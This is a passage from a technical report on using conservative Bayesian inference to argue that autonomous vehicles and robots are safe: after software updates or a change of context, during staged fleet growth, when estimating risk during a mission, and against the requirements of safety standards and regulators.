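Here φ is the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. The same mathematics applies to a vehicle that moves to a new city, where X is its pfm in the old city and Y is its pfm in the new one.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case prior contains only three pairs of vehicles, provided that θ and φ add up to more than 1. If they don't, the worst-case confidence is zero.

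| Old version | New version | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| at the goal | at the goal | θ + φ − 1 |
| just worse than the claimed bound | just worse than the claimed bound | 1 − θ |
| at the floor | just worse than the claimed bound | 1 − φ |

After n_A old miles and n_B new ones, all without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the new version satisfies the bound is approximately

G / (G + B + D)

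where

G = (θ + φ − 1)e^(−ε(n_A + n_B))

B = (1 − θ)e^(−p(n_A + n_B))

D = (1 − φ)e^(−p × n_B)

Safe miles driven by the old version reduce B, because a bad old version would probably have failed by now. Only safe miles driven by the new version reduce D, where the old version is nearly perfect and the update made it worse.

### What 69 million old miles are worth

Suppose an assessor with 90% prior confidence requires 69 million miles without a death to support a claim of human-level safety. The old version has just met that requirement when the company updates the software.

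If φ is 1, the third pair disappears, and old miles count exactly like new ones. The new version needs no further driving.

If φ is 0.99, the three pairs start with probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. The old miles reduce the 0.10 to 0.047, don't change the 0.01 and barely change the 0.89. The odds that the new version satisfies the bound are then about 15.5 to 1. Raising them to the required 19 to 1 takes 19 million new miles.

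If φ is 0.8, the starting probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The old miles bring the odds to only 2.8 to 1, and the new version has to drive 177 million miles. (Zhao and colleagues, who take the figure from a graph, give about 170 million.)

| Old miles without a death | New miles needed, φ = 1 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 million | 177 million |
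| 360 million | 0 | 0 | 161 million |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 167 million |
| 20 billion | 0 | 59 million | 359 million |
| 100 billion | 0 | 867 million | 1.17 billion |

The old record therefore reduces the new miles required by 60 million at φ = 0.99, but by only 17 million at φ = 0.8. At φ = 0.8, no amount of old driving can bring the requirement below 161 million miles. The old miles can be enough by themselves only if φ is about 0.96 or higher.

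Zhao and colleagues point out an apparent paradox: the new version needs 177 million miles, although the old one needed only 69 million and the assessor thinks the new one is probably no worse. This happens because the 90% prior confidence applied only to the old version, and the stated beliefs guarantee only 70% prior confidence in the new one. An assessor who has direct evidence that the new version meets the goal should add it as a further belief.

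Small doubts also accumulate over repeated updates. If each update has a 1% chance of making the vehicle worse, confidence that it is no worse after 20 updates than it was originally may be as low as 80%. A fleet the size of Waymo's, driving roughly four million miles a week, would need about 44 weeks to drive the 177 million miles that this φ requires. Its operator would probably have updated the software again long before then.

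### When a long safe record counts against the new version

The last two rows of the table show that, strangely, more safe driving with the old version can increase the amount of new driving required. An assessor with φ = 0.99 needs no new miles after one billion safe miles with the old version, but needs 59 million after 20 billion. New miles become necessary again after about 14 billion old miles, and the requirement then grows without limit, by one new mile for every 99 old ones.

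This happens because a vehicle exactly at the goal still averages one death every 9.2 billion miles. After tens of billions of miles without a death, the old version looks better than the goal and is more likely to be at the floor. In the worst-case prior, an old version at the floor always has a bad successor. So as the old record improves, the new version becomes more likely to be bad. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

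No road fleet will drive 14 billion miles without a death, but the effect matters for less demanding claims. An industrial vehicle might have a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claimed bound of one in 1,000. With θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.99, the new version needs no miles of its own if the old one has driven between about 1,150 and 15,400 miles without a failure. After 50,000 such miles, the new version needs 3,800 of its own, compared with only 950 if there were no old record.

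Experience rarely suggests that an excellent old version implies an inadequate new one. Salako and colleagues treat such an absurd worst case as a sign that the assessor may have omitted or misstated a belief.

Either of two changes to the assessor's beliefs would remove the effect. If the goal is fault-freeness, which a long clean record never counts against, the required new mileage falls to a fixed level and stays there. The effect also disappears if the assessor is certain that no update makes the vehicle a hundred times more dangerous. In the road example, any old version that met the goal would then still match human drivers after the update. That certainty is plausible for a small correction to conventional code, but much harder to defend for a retrained network.

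### When both versions have evidence of their own

The developers of a new version usually verify it too, so the assessor may be 90% confident that each version meets the goal. Salako and colleagues extend the theorem to this case. In the road example, after 69 million miles with the old version, the two sets of beliefs lead to the following requirements.

| φ | New miles needed, 90% confidence in the old version only | New miles needed, 90% confidence in each version |
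|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 19 million | 11 million |
| 0.95 | 72 million | 47 million |
| 0.9 | 117 million | 81 million |
| 0.8 | 177 million | 81 million |

Testing the new version from scratch would take 69 million miles to reach the same 90% confidence. The old record therefore reduces the required mileage only if φ is above about 0.92. Below that, including it increases the mileage.

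The cause is again an odd pairing. The stated beliefs allow a 10% chance that the new version is good and the old one is so bad that it fails on every mile. A single safe mile by the old version rules out this pair, which had counted towards confidence in the new version. If φ is 0.9 or less, that safe mile lowers the worst-case confidence in the new version from 90% to 89%. Salako and colleagues acknowledge that their assessor states no belief about how likely both versions are to meet the goal. Two versions of one product probably succeed or fail together, and adding that belief would exclude most of these pairs.

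They also try a stronger form of φ, in which the new version is just as likely to be an improvement whether the old one was good or bad. This lowers the requirement when the old record is long, but the requirement still rises eventually. An assessor must choose between such forms on the evidence, and Salako and colleagues call it unethical to pick whichever gives the most favourable answer.

Other studies of this problem assume different prior beliefs. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers software whose successor is thought to be better. There too, some prior confidence in fault-freeness allows stronger claims. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extends the results for improved vehicles. According to Salako and Muhammad,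 a follow-up adds confidence in fault-freeness and shows that earlier operation can help when there is little data from after the change.

### Grounds for believing that a change did no harm

Because φ matters so much, the assessor needs good grounds for its value. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of change, some of which support a high φ much better than others.

One of the strongest cases for applying past safe driving to a new version is when the only change is an added independent safety monitor. The new system then fails only on inputs where the old one failed and the monitor didn't help. Some doubt remains, because added safety equipment occasionally causes failures of its own.

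Correcting known defects gives weaker support, since corrections sometimes introduce new faults. Using a better development process gives even weaker support, because a process that usually improves the product may fail to do so in a particular case.

A retrained network usually has only this last kind of support. Retraining adjusts the weights that produce every answer, so a network that has learned to recognise pedestrians in fog may now miss some in daylight that it used to detect. Its failures are not a subset of the old ones, even if they are fewer.

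A developer could use the history of earlier updates to estimate how often an update makes the vehicle less safe. By the rule of three, if none of about 300 earlier updates did so, the developer would have 95% classical confidence that at least 99% of such updates do no harm. But it is hard to know that none did, because a fleet rarely drives far enough between updates to measure its fatality rate. The developer could compare versions on more frequent events, but would have to show that these events rise and fall with fatal crashes.

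Even a product with a long record can change for the worse. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how badly an assessment made before operation can go wrong. The aircraft was an update of a model that airlines had flown for decades.

When the surroundings change, the strongest argument for relying on past safe driving is that the old conditions were harder. If the vehicle's failure probability in each kind of situation stays the same, and dangerous situations are less common in the new city, then its overall failure probability must be lower. Either assumption can be wrong. For example, rain may be rarer in the new city, but drivers there may react to it differently, so the vehicle's failure probability in rain may change.

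### From winter to summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this reasoning to an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. It counts scenarios (short episodes of traffic) instead of miles. In its invented example, adverse scenarios fall from 14% of the total in winter to 9% in summer, and the paper uses this drop to justify φ = 0.9. The drop supports the direction of the claim, but it doesn't explain why φ should be 0.9 rather than 0.8 or 0.99.

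In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor is 80% confident for each season that a vehicle fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence in this claim is 84.4% without any winter data, and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios.

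Neither figure can be the worst case, because a prior that satisfies all the stated beliefs gives lower ones. It has four parts:

| Prior probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | zero | just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | just above 1 in 1,000 | just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | certain failure | 1 in 10,000 |

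Under this prior, the winter data raise the confidence from 82.7% to 84.7%, a gain of two percentage points rather than five and a half.

Their general finding, that old evidence can partly replace new evidence, still holds. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, compared with about 160 under the four-part prior. They also describe the benefit as levelling off, but with the four-part prior it peaks at 86% after about 2,200 winter scenarios and then declines, for the same reason as in the road example.

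### Growing a fleet in stages

When a company expands its fleet, the vehicle stays the same, but the fleet covers more miles and so has more chances of a crash. Proving that a vehicle is as safe as human drivers takes a very long time, but the company may only need to know whether the next few months are likely to pass without an accident.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies an earlier version of the idea to aviation. An aircraft type makes roughly 1,000 test flights before certification but may make 100 million or more flights in its lifetime. The tests cannot support a prediction for all those flights, but they may support one for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are in service. If those months pass safely, they then support a prediction for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

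Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how much confidence this gives. They start with an assessor who has confidence θ that the vehicle is fault-free, so θ here refers to a failure probability of exactly zero. The vehicle has driven T miles without a mishap and will now drive another kT. Let u be the chance that a faulty vehicle would have completed the first T miles. The chance that the next stretch is also free of mishaps is then

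R = [θ + (1 − θ)u^(1+k)] / [θ + (1 − θ)u]

The assessor doesn't know u, so CBI uses the value that makes R smallest. As with the nuclear protection system, the worst value of u lies between the two extremes. Spreading the doubt over several kinds of faulty vehicle can only raise R.

When the next stretch is as long as the past one, k is 1 and the worst case has a simple formula:

R = 2[√(a(a + 1)) − a], with a = θ / (1 − θ)

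For θ = 0.9, a is 9 and R is 0.974. The worst case is a faulty vehicle with u = 0.487, or about an even chance of having survived this far.

| Confidence that the vehicle is fault-free | Next stretch a tenth as long as the past | As long as the past | Five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 65.2% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 94.0% |
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Bishop and colleagues report the 94% figure, and the other entries follow from their equation. The result depends on the ratio of the two stretches' lengths, not on their absolute lengths, and it never falls below θ, however long the next stretch is.

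### The risk at the start

The table does not apply to the first stretch of driving, because there is no past driving to rule anything out. A faulty vehicle might crash at once, so with θ = 0.9 the company accepts up to a 10% chance of a mishap. In an example from Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million missions, but it might otherwise fail once in a hundred. The average chance of failure early on is then about one in a thousand, almost all of it due to the 10% doubt.

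Such doubts are realistic. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

A company could begin with 10,000 miles and then double its total at each later stage, reaching 82 million miles after 13 doublings. The worst-case risk of a mishap is 10% in the first stage and 2.6% in each later one. The overall risk across all stages is still at most 10%, because the assessor is 90% confident that no mishap will ever occur.

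Smaller steps do not make a mishap less likely over the same distance. If each stage adds a tenth to the total mileage, the risk per stage drops to 0.4%, but doubling the mileage takes about seven stages. Growing slowly helps because, if the vehicle does have a fault, the company may find it while few vehicles are on the road, and can stop the others before they have the same accident.

### From miles to months

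Companies plan in months, but the rule limits miles, which a growing fleet uses up faster. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor wants 95% confidence and is 92% confident that the vehicle is fault-free. This allows five times as many further miles as the fleet has already driven safely (k = 5), so a fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months may run for another ten.

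If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the total mileage grows with the square of time, and the fleet may keep growing for

(√(k + 1) − 1) × the time since production began

For k = 5 the multiplier is 1.45, so one safe year supports about 17 more months. The production rate doesn't affect the multiplier as long as it stays constant. If the company doubles production after five safe years, the further period those years support shrinks from 7.2 years to 5.8.

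In their detailed example, five vehicles run for two years on a restricted site, such as a mine, and then ten more join every month. The period of 95% confidence drops to about ten months when the expansion starts. If the company instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never falls below 15 months. A manager who needs at least a year's warning could therefore choose the slower schedule.

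For vehicles on public roads, Bishop and colleagues suppose 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, since they do not expect much confidence in fault-freeness. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, such a low rate is nearly the same as zero for about the first 100 car-months. If the company accepts a 10% risk of an accident at each stage, k is 3. One car could run for a month, three cars for the next month and nine for the third. The resulting 13 car-months of safe driving would support another 39, or just over four months with nine cars.

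The same reasoning also works for a goal above zero, using the beliefs from the road example. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the goal was met can, after 69 million miles without a death, be at least 96.6% confident that the next 69 million miles will also be free of deaths.

### Where staged deployment stops working

A single mishap reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, because it proves that the vehicle is not fault-free. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when even one accident would be alarming, but too harsh later, because any large fleet of road vehicles will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe. They leave for future work the period after the first few mishaps but before there are enough for ordinary statistics.

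If the belief is that the failure rate is low, rather than that the system has no faults, the prediction can be no better than that rate allows. Similarly, CBI cannot support claims stricter than the goal. Bishop and colleagues expect developers to gather other evidence to support a stricter belief as the fleet grows.

The calculation also assumes that the vehicle and its use stay the same, which for most road vehicles is true only between updates. Bishop and colleagues suggest combining staged deployment with the results on changed software, but have not yet done so. If the company updates the vehicle after T safe miles, with θ = 0.9 in the fault-free sense and φ = 0.99, a rough upper bound on the chance of a mishap over the next T miles is 3.7%. This is the sum of the chance that the new version has a mishap because of the old version's faults, which is at most 2.6%, and the chance that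 it has one because the update made it worse, which is at most (1 − φ)/θ, or 1.1%. With φ = 0.8, the bound rises to 25%.

### Why falling disengagement rates do not settle the matter

Developers can also point out that disengagements tend to become rarer as the software improves. A falling rate seems to show that each version is safer than the last, which would justify a high φ.

Zhao and colleagues warn that drivers may come to trust the car too much. The disengagement rate can then fall while the danger grows. Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations in a million miles, and its test driver takes over in 95 of them. After an update, the car gets into only 50 over the same distance, but the driver takes over in only 40. Disengagements have fallen by 58%, while the dangerous situations that nobody dealt with have doubled from 5 to 10. A company that rewards its teams for a low disengagement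 rate may also encourage drivers to hold back when they should take over.

In their 2019 study of Waymo's disengagements, Zhao and colleagues checked how well reliability growth models had predicted earlier data and used the errors to correct later forecasts, a step known as recalibration. But if the latest version is much worse than the trend suggests, even a recalibrated model based on perfect data cannot show this until failures start to occur.

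A trend could support a safety claim if developers had good evidence that every update makes dangerous failures rarer. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet found an argument that establishes this, and that finding one may not be feasible. They suggest that it could help to limit how the software may learn, run intensive simulations before each release, and use libraries of regression tests, which check that a new version still handles situations the old one could.

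Waiting for deaths to show that an update has made the software less safe takes far too long. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and its software has improved steadily until it causes one death per billion miles. An update then raises that rate tenfold. On average, the fleet would drive for 25 weeks before the first death after the update, and a growth model fitted to its disengagements could keep predicting improvement throughout that time.

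## How are these methods used for robots?

Assessors would apply CBI to a road vehicle before it enters service or after it changes. Robotics researchers have also run CBI on board robots, so that a robot can recalculate the risk of its mission as it works. Researchers who train robots to grasp objects or find their way around often have to judge a new policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action, from only 10 or 20 trials.

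### Recalculating risk during a mission

A robot that inspects pipelines or nuclear plants may work where operators cannot easily reach or contact it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an underwater vehicle that searches for a panel and turns its valves. The paper models the mission as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability of moving from one to another at each time step. Some states are normal, such as searching, while unsafe states, such as being in muddy water, can lead to an ordinary or a catastrophic failure.

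A program called a probabilistic model checker uses the chain to calculate how likely the mission is to succeed or to end in catastrophe. Before launch, it derives a formula for each likelihood, with the unknown probabilities as variables. During the mission, the on-board computer only has to insert its latest estimates, and the vehicle can abort or restart if the result violates a limit.

The vehicle soon has plenty of data on ordinary events, such as entering muddy water, but none on catastrophes. Engineers would normally redesign the vehicle after a catastrophe, which makes the earlier data obsolete. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a different estimator for each type of event.

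For a catastrophe, the assessor states a confidence θ that the vehicle can never suffer one from a given unsafe state. The vehicle then counts the steps, n, that it spends in that state without a catastrophe. As with the nuclear protection system, the worst case puts the remaining doubt at an intermediate failure probability, here about 1/(n + 1). The expected probability of a catastrophe on the next step is then at most

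(1 − θ) / [θ(n + 1)] × [1 − 1/(n + 1)]ⁿ

For large n, this is close to 0.37(1 − θ)/(θn). The computer inserts this number into the mission formula. Using an average here is conservative, because uncertainty about the true value can only lower the probability of at least one catastrophe below the formula's result.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 49 simulated missions in which the true probability was 1 in 100,000 per step. With θ = 0.9, the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, about three times the true value. For the whole next mission, the model checker calculated a chance of catastrophe between 0.08% and 0.16% and a chance of success between 86% and 96%.

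The estimate depends heavily on θ. According to the formula, the estimate corresponds to about 1,280 steps in muddy water. A uniform prior would have given about 1 in 1,280 for the same record, which is 24 times higher. The assessor's belief was also wrong in this simulation, since a catastrophe was possible. The clean record had a 96% chance of lasting about 4,100 steps, at which point the estimate would fall below the true probability and no longer be conservative. An assessor who isn't sure that a catastrophe is impossible should state a small positive goal instead of zero.

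### Estimating ordinary events

For an event that recurs, the assessor gives a best guess, p₀, and the number of observations that the guess is worth, n₀. After k events in n steps, the estimate is

(n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Since few people can justify exact values for p₀ and n₀, the assessor gives a range for each, and the method calculates the lowest and highest results. In the simulation, the assessor put the chance of leaving muddy water at each step between 10% and 40%, and gave this guess the weight of 100 to 300 observations. After 49 missions, the range had narrowed to 27–33%; the true value was 30%.

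These ranges show how much the prior matters, but they do not account for an unlucky sample. For one rarer event with a true probability of 0.1%, the range after 49 missions was 0.14% to 0.32%, which does not include the true value.

When the data fall outside the assessor's range of guesses, the result becomes less certain and its range can widen. Zhao and colleagues propose using this widening as a warning. For example, if a faulty sensor fails to recognise muddy water, the vehicle may go on searching at the wrong speed and record neither muddy water nor a panel. Several ranges would then widen together, which suggests that the vehicle's estimate of its own state is wrong.

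Averages respond slowly to sudden changes. Suppose an event occurs on 10% of 1,000 steps and its probability then jumps to 50%. After another 100 steps, the overall average is still only about 14%. The method in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) searches for the moment of change when the range widens, then restarts the estimator with new prior ranges. It cannot detect a change in the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no events to compare.

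### Cleaning chains at a wind farm

Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, extend both estimators to rates of events over time. For a one-off event, the assessor can divide the possible rates into any number of intervals and give each a probability. If the event has not happened in time t, a rate λ has likelihood e^(−λt). The method finds the highest expected rate by searching for the worst single point in each interval, and the lowest by dividing each interval's probability between the interval's two ends.

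The lower estimate is useful for desirable events, such as finishing a difficult job, because the pessimistic assumption is that they happen rarely. Earlier CBI estimators gave only an upper limit on the rate, which is suitable for failures.

In the case study, an underwater robot inspects six chains that anchor floating wind turbines, and cleans those that marine growth has covered. If cleaning fails, the robot may try again or move on. Very rarely, cleaning damages the chain or the robot. The robot's plan must keep the chance of such damage to 5% or less and the expected energy use within what remains in the battery. Among the plans that meet both limits, the robot picks one that cleans as many chains as possible.

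The assessor's beliefs about damage are roughly as follows, apart from small random variations that the researchers added.

| Damage events per unit of cleaning time | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 million | 88% |
| Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| Higher | 2% |

The last row has by far the largest effect. Before any cleaning, these beliefs set no upper limit on the expected damage rate. After 1,000 time units without damage, the highest estimate is about 7.5 in a million, which is 75 times the top of the middle range. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the 2% doubt, so stricter values in the first two rows would hardly change it.

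The researchers show the robot's decisions at the third chain, where it had eight plans to choose from. Before each attempt, it updated its estimates and rechecked the plans.

| Attempt at the third chain | Plans that met both limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | failed |
| Second | 7 | failed |
| Third | 5 | cleaned |

The rejected plans were ruled out by the energy limit, and the conservative damage estimate did not rule out any plan. These decisions therefore show that the planning loop works but provide little evidence about the damage estimate. The valve and wind-farm missions were both simulated, so neither shows how well the estimators predict real catastrophes.

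The estimators take negligible computing time, and the model checker takes nearly all of it. The model checker has to check 64 combinations of chains at the first chain, and the number halves at each later chain. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated robot would have more unknown rates to estimate, and that someone with the right expertise must build the Markov model. If this person leaves out a hazard, it has no effect on the result, however conservative the estimators are.

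A newer framework, ULTIMATE, links several models, one of which can describe a learned component. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a robot arm that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. A neural network estimates whether the person is comfortable. One model turns the network's measured accuracy into the chance that its output is correct, and another uses that chance to select fast or slow dressing. ULTIMATE accepts both Bayesian and classical estimates of such quantities. For a rare and dangerous error, a conservative estimate might be a better input than a measured average.

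### What 20 successes in 20 trials can show

A policy that picks up cups succeeds in all 20 test trials. A policy with a true success rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of doing the same, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The trials therefore show only that the success rate is at least about 86%, at 95% classical confidence.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 83.2% for the same record because it uses a two-sided interval with a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Readers who compare published bounds need to check whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

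Comparing two policies takes many more trials than most laboratories run. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, for a test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 trials each, the policies would succeed 12 and 14 times on average, and chance could easily produce or reverse a difference that small.

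### How laboratories report their results

Small samples remain common. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs 10 episodes per task and gives a margin of about 19 percentage points for a success rate near 90%. That interval would extend to 109%, because the normal approximation is unreliable near 0% and 100%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, which stay within those limits. For 10 trials, they run from 60% to 98% after nine successes and from 72% to 100% after ten. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task, and otherwise relies on totals across tasks.

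*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) compares robot teams that share little information with a reference team that has all of it. Both face the same scenarios, so only scenarios where one succeeds and the other fails affect the estimated difference in success rate. The study accepts a team if an exact lower bound, adjusted for the number of comparisons, puts its success rate at most five percentage points below the reference team's.

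Many published comparisons still lack basic information. According to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the RoboArena project runs thousands of trials at seven institutions without telling the evaluators which policy is which, but reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The review also quotes a warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

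Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials needed because they can stop early. *Physical AI* describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials than comparable methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to scores that give credit for partial progress. In one example in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, using a continuous score instead of recording only success or failure reduces the number of trials needed to establish a difference from 80 to 18. However, a better average score does not necessarily mean fewer complete failures, so a safety claim still requires counting those failures.

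Simulation can also replace some physical trials. Researchers run the same cases in the simulator and on the robot, measure the average difference, and use it to correct a much larger set of simulated results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that this reduces the number of physical trials by up to a quarter when the simulated and physical results agree closely, but not at all when they are nearly unrelated.

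Bayesian analyses usually start from a uniform prior. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses one and plots each policy's full posterior distribution instead of a single percentage. As in the vehicle examples, this prior gives nearly the same bound as the classical method, 87% instead of 86% after 20 successes in 20 trials. The study pools the trials from all tasks for its overall results. A policy that always succeeds at nine tasks and always fails at the tenth would have a 90% success rate with a narrow interval, which would mislead anyone who needs the tenth task.

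### The same test under CBI

No published work appears to apply CBI to a learned manipulation or navigation policy. Recent extensions, such as Salako and Muhammad's, concern software reliability in general. But the theorem that Zhao and colleagues proved for vehicles also holds if each trial is a grasp instead of a mile driven.

Suppose a laboratory wants 95% confidence that a policy fails in at most 10% of trials, and its engineering goal is a 1% failure rate. The table gives the number of failure-free trials the laboratory needs.

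| Method | Trials without a failure | Chance that a policy with 10% failures passes | Chance that a policy with 1% failures passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 29 | 5% | 75% |
| CBI, θ = 0.8 | 17 | 17% | 84% |
| CBI, θ = 0.3 | 40 | 1.5% | 67% |

With 80% prior confidence, CBI saves 12 trials. If a trial takes two minutes, that is 24 minutes of work.

Justifying the 80% could take far longer. If 14 earlier policies of the same kind all met the 1% goal, the laboratory would have 95% classical confidence that at least 80% of such policies do. Checking each one at 95% confidence takes 299 failure-free trials, or nearly 4,200 for all 14. At 12 trials saved per new policy, the laboratory would need about 350 new policies to save as many trials as it had run, unless it already had the records from robots in service. The number of trials needed may be why robotics researchers have shown little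 interest in CBI.

After a failure, CBI requires more trials than a classical test, but the laboratory can still run them. With a floor of 1 failure in 1,000 trials, CBI requires 61 trials in total after one failure at θ = 0.8 and 82 at θ = 0.3. A classical test that allowed for one failure from the start requires 46. Lowering the floor to 1 in 10,000 adds about 21 trials, which take less than an hour.

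### Why a laboratory has it easier than a road fleet

The target here is one failure in ten attempts, far looser than any target for road deaths. Most failures in a laboratory are also harmless. If the robot drops a cup, somebody puts it back and the test continues, so researchers can collect enough failures for ordinary statistics to work.

Experimenters can also choose the test conditions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) draws its trials at random from a stated distribution of objects, lighting and starting positions. This makes the independent-trials model much easier to defend than it is for consecutive miles on a road. However, *Physical AI* points out that a shared setup, the same operator or continuous running can still make the results dependent.

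The resulting bound applies only to the distribution of conditions that the experimenter chose, and conditions in a customer's kitchen may be quite different. The doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore distinguishes reliable operation from good results in controlled tests. It also studies ways to detect likely failures while the robot works.

A high success rate also does not show that a robot is safe. After 20 trials without an injury, the classical upper bound on the injury rate is still 14% of tasks. Showing that a robot injures someone in at most 1 task in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without an injury, or 14 months of continuous two-minute trials. Under CBI, an assessor who is 80% confident before testing that the robot meets a goal ten times stricter would need about 173,000 trials. That would save nearly six months, enough to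 make the work of justifying that confidence worthwhile.

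## Would safety standards and regulators accept such an argument?

None of the main vehicle standards or regulations appears to require CBI, but the newer ones allow it. The older standards mostly assess software by how engineers developed it, without assigning it a failure probability. Newer rules call for the manufacturer to provide a safety case, a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence, and that evidence can include a probability.

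### From rules for parts to arguments about vehicles

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets for safety functions. At its strictest level, a continuously operating function may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours. For software, however, the standard mainly prescribes development methods, which become more demanding at each level. An annex describes statistical testing, but it uses classical confidence levels.

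ISO 26262 treats car software similarly. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved can control it. Salako and Muhammad explain that the resulting integrity level, from A to D, sets how rigorous and independent the development and checking must be. The standard also has a "proven in use" route for components with a long service record. A level D component needs 1.2 billion hours without an incident that could violate a safety goal, which gives 70% classical confidence that such incidents occur less than once per billion hours.

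A component exactly at that limit has a 30% chance of completing the 1.2 billion hours. To reach 95% posterior confidence from the same record, an assessor using CBI would need to be 85% confident beforehand that the component was a hundred times better than the limit. Anyone who treats the proven-in-use record as near-certain evidence is therefore relying on a strong, unstated prior.

Few learned components could use this route. At 30 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles amount to about nine million hours, less than 1% of what level D requires, and the software changed repeatedly during that time.

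ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in fog. Developers choose an acceptable risk and derive a validation target from it, such as a distance to drive without the hazardous event. Betschinske and colleagues showed that the standard's example is consistent with a flat prior. An assessor could replace that prior with the beliefs CBI uses and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged, so this is probably the easiest place to introduce the method.

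ISO/PAS 8800 extends both car standards to artificial intelligence. Salako and Muhammad describe it as guidance for building convincing safety claims about AI components. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the whole safety case and how well the evidence supports it. Neither document sets a failure probability that every system must meet. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* describes ISO/TS 5083, which gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of automated driving systems but exempts those already in operation or development when it was published.

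### What the European Union requires

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles come closest to the kind of claim CBI supports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of manual driving in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, using crash data where they exist. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an overall criterion for bringing a system to market. Manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if they can show that these lead to an acceptable risk.

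At 30 miles per hour, the suggested criterion is about a third of the American death rate used in the earlier examples. The table shows how long a fleet would have to operate without a death to support the criterion at 95% confidence, if the engineering goal is again a hundred times stricter. The last column assumes 1,500 vehicles that each run 12 hours a day.

| Method | Hours without a death | Time for 1,500 vehicles |
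|---|---|---|
| Classical | 30 million | 4.6 years |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 7.5 million | 1.1 years |
| CBI, θ = 0.5 | 30 million | 4.5 years |
| CBI, θ = 0.1 | 52 million | 7.9 years |

The fleet size comes from the EU's limit for small series. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), driverless vehicles have been allowed on the market since 2022 under exemptions that cap registrations at 1,500 a year for each type. The 2026 regulation begins to lift the cap, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for valet parking tests.

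A single claim about the death rate would meet only part of the 2022 requirements. The manufacturer must show that the system does not increase risk, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. If pedestrians crossing the road account for 5% of deaths in human driving, a purely statistical claim about that scenario takes 20 times as much driving as the overall claim, or 600 million hours without such a death under the classical approach. Manufacturers will therefore rely on track tests and simulation for individual scenarios, and CBI could at most support the overall claim.

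### The UN regulation and Britain's principles

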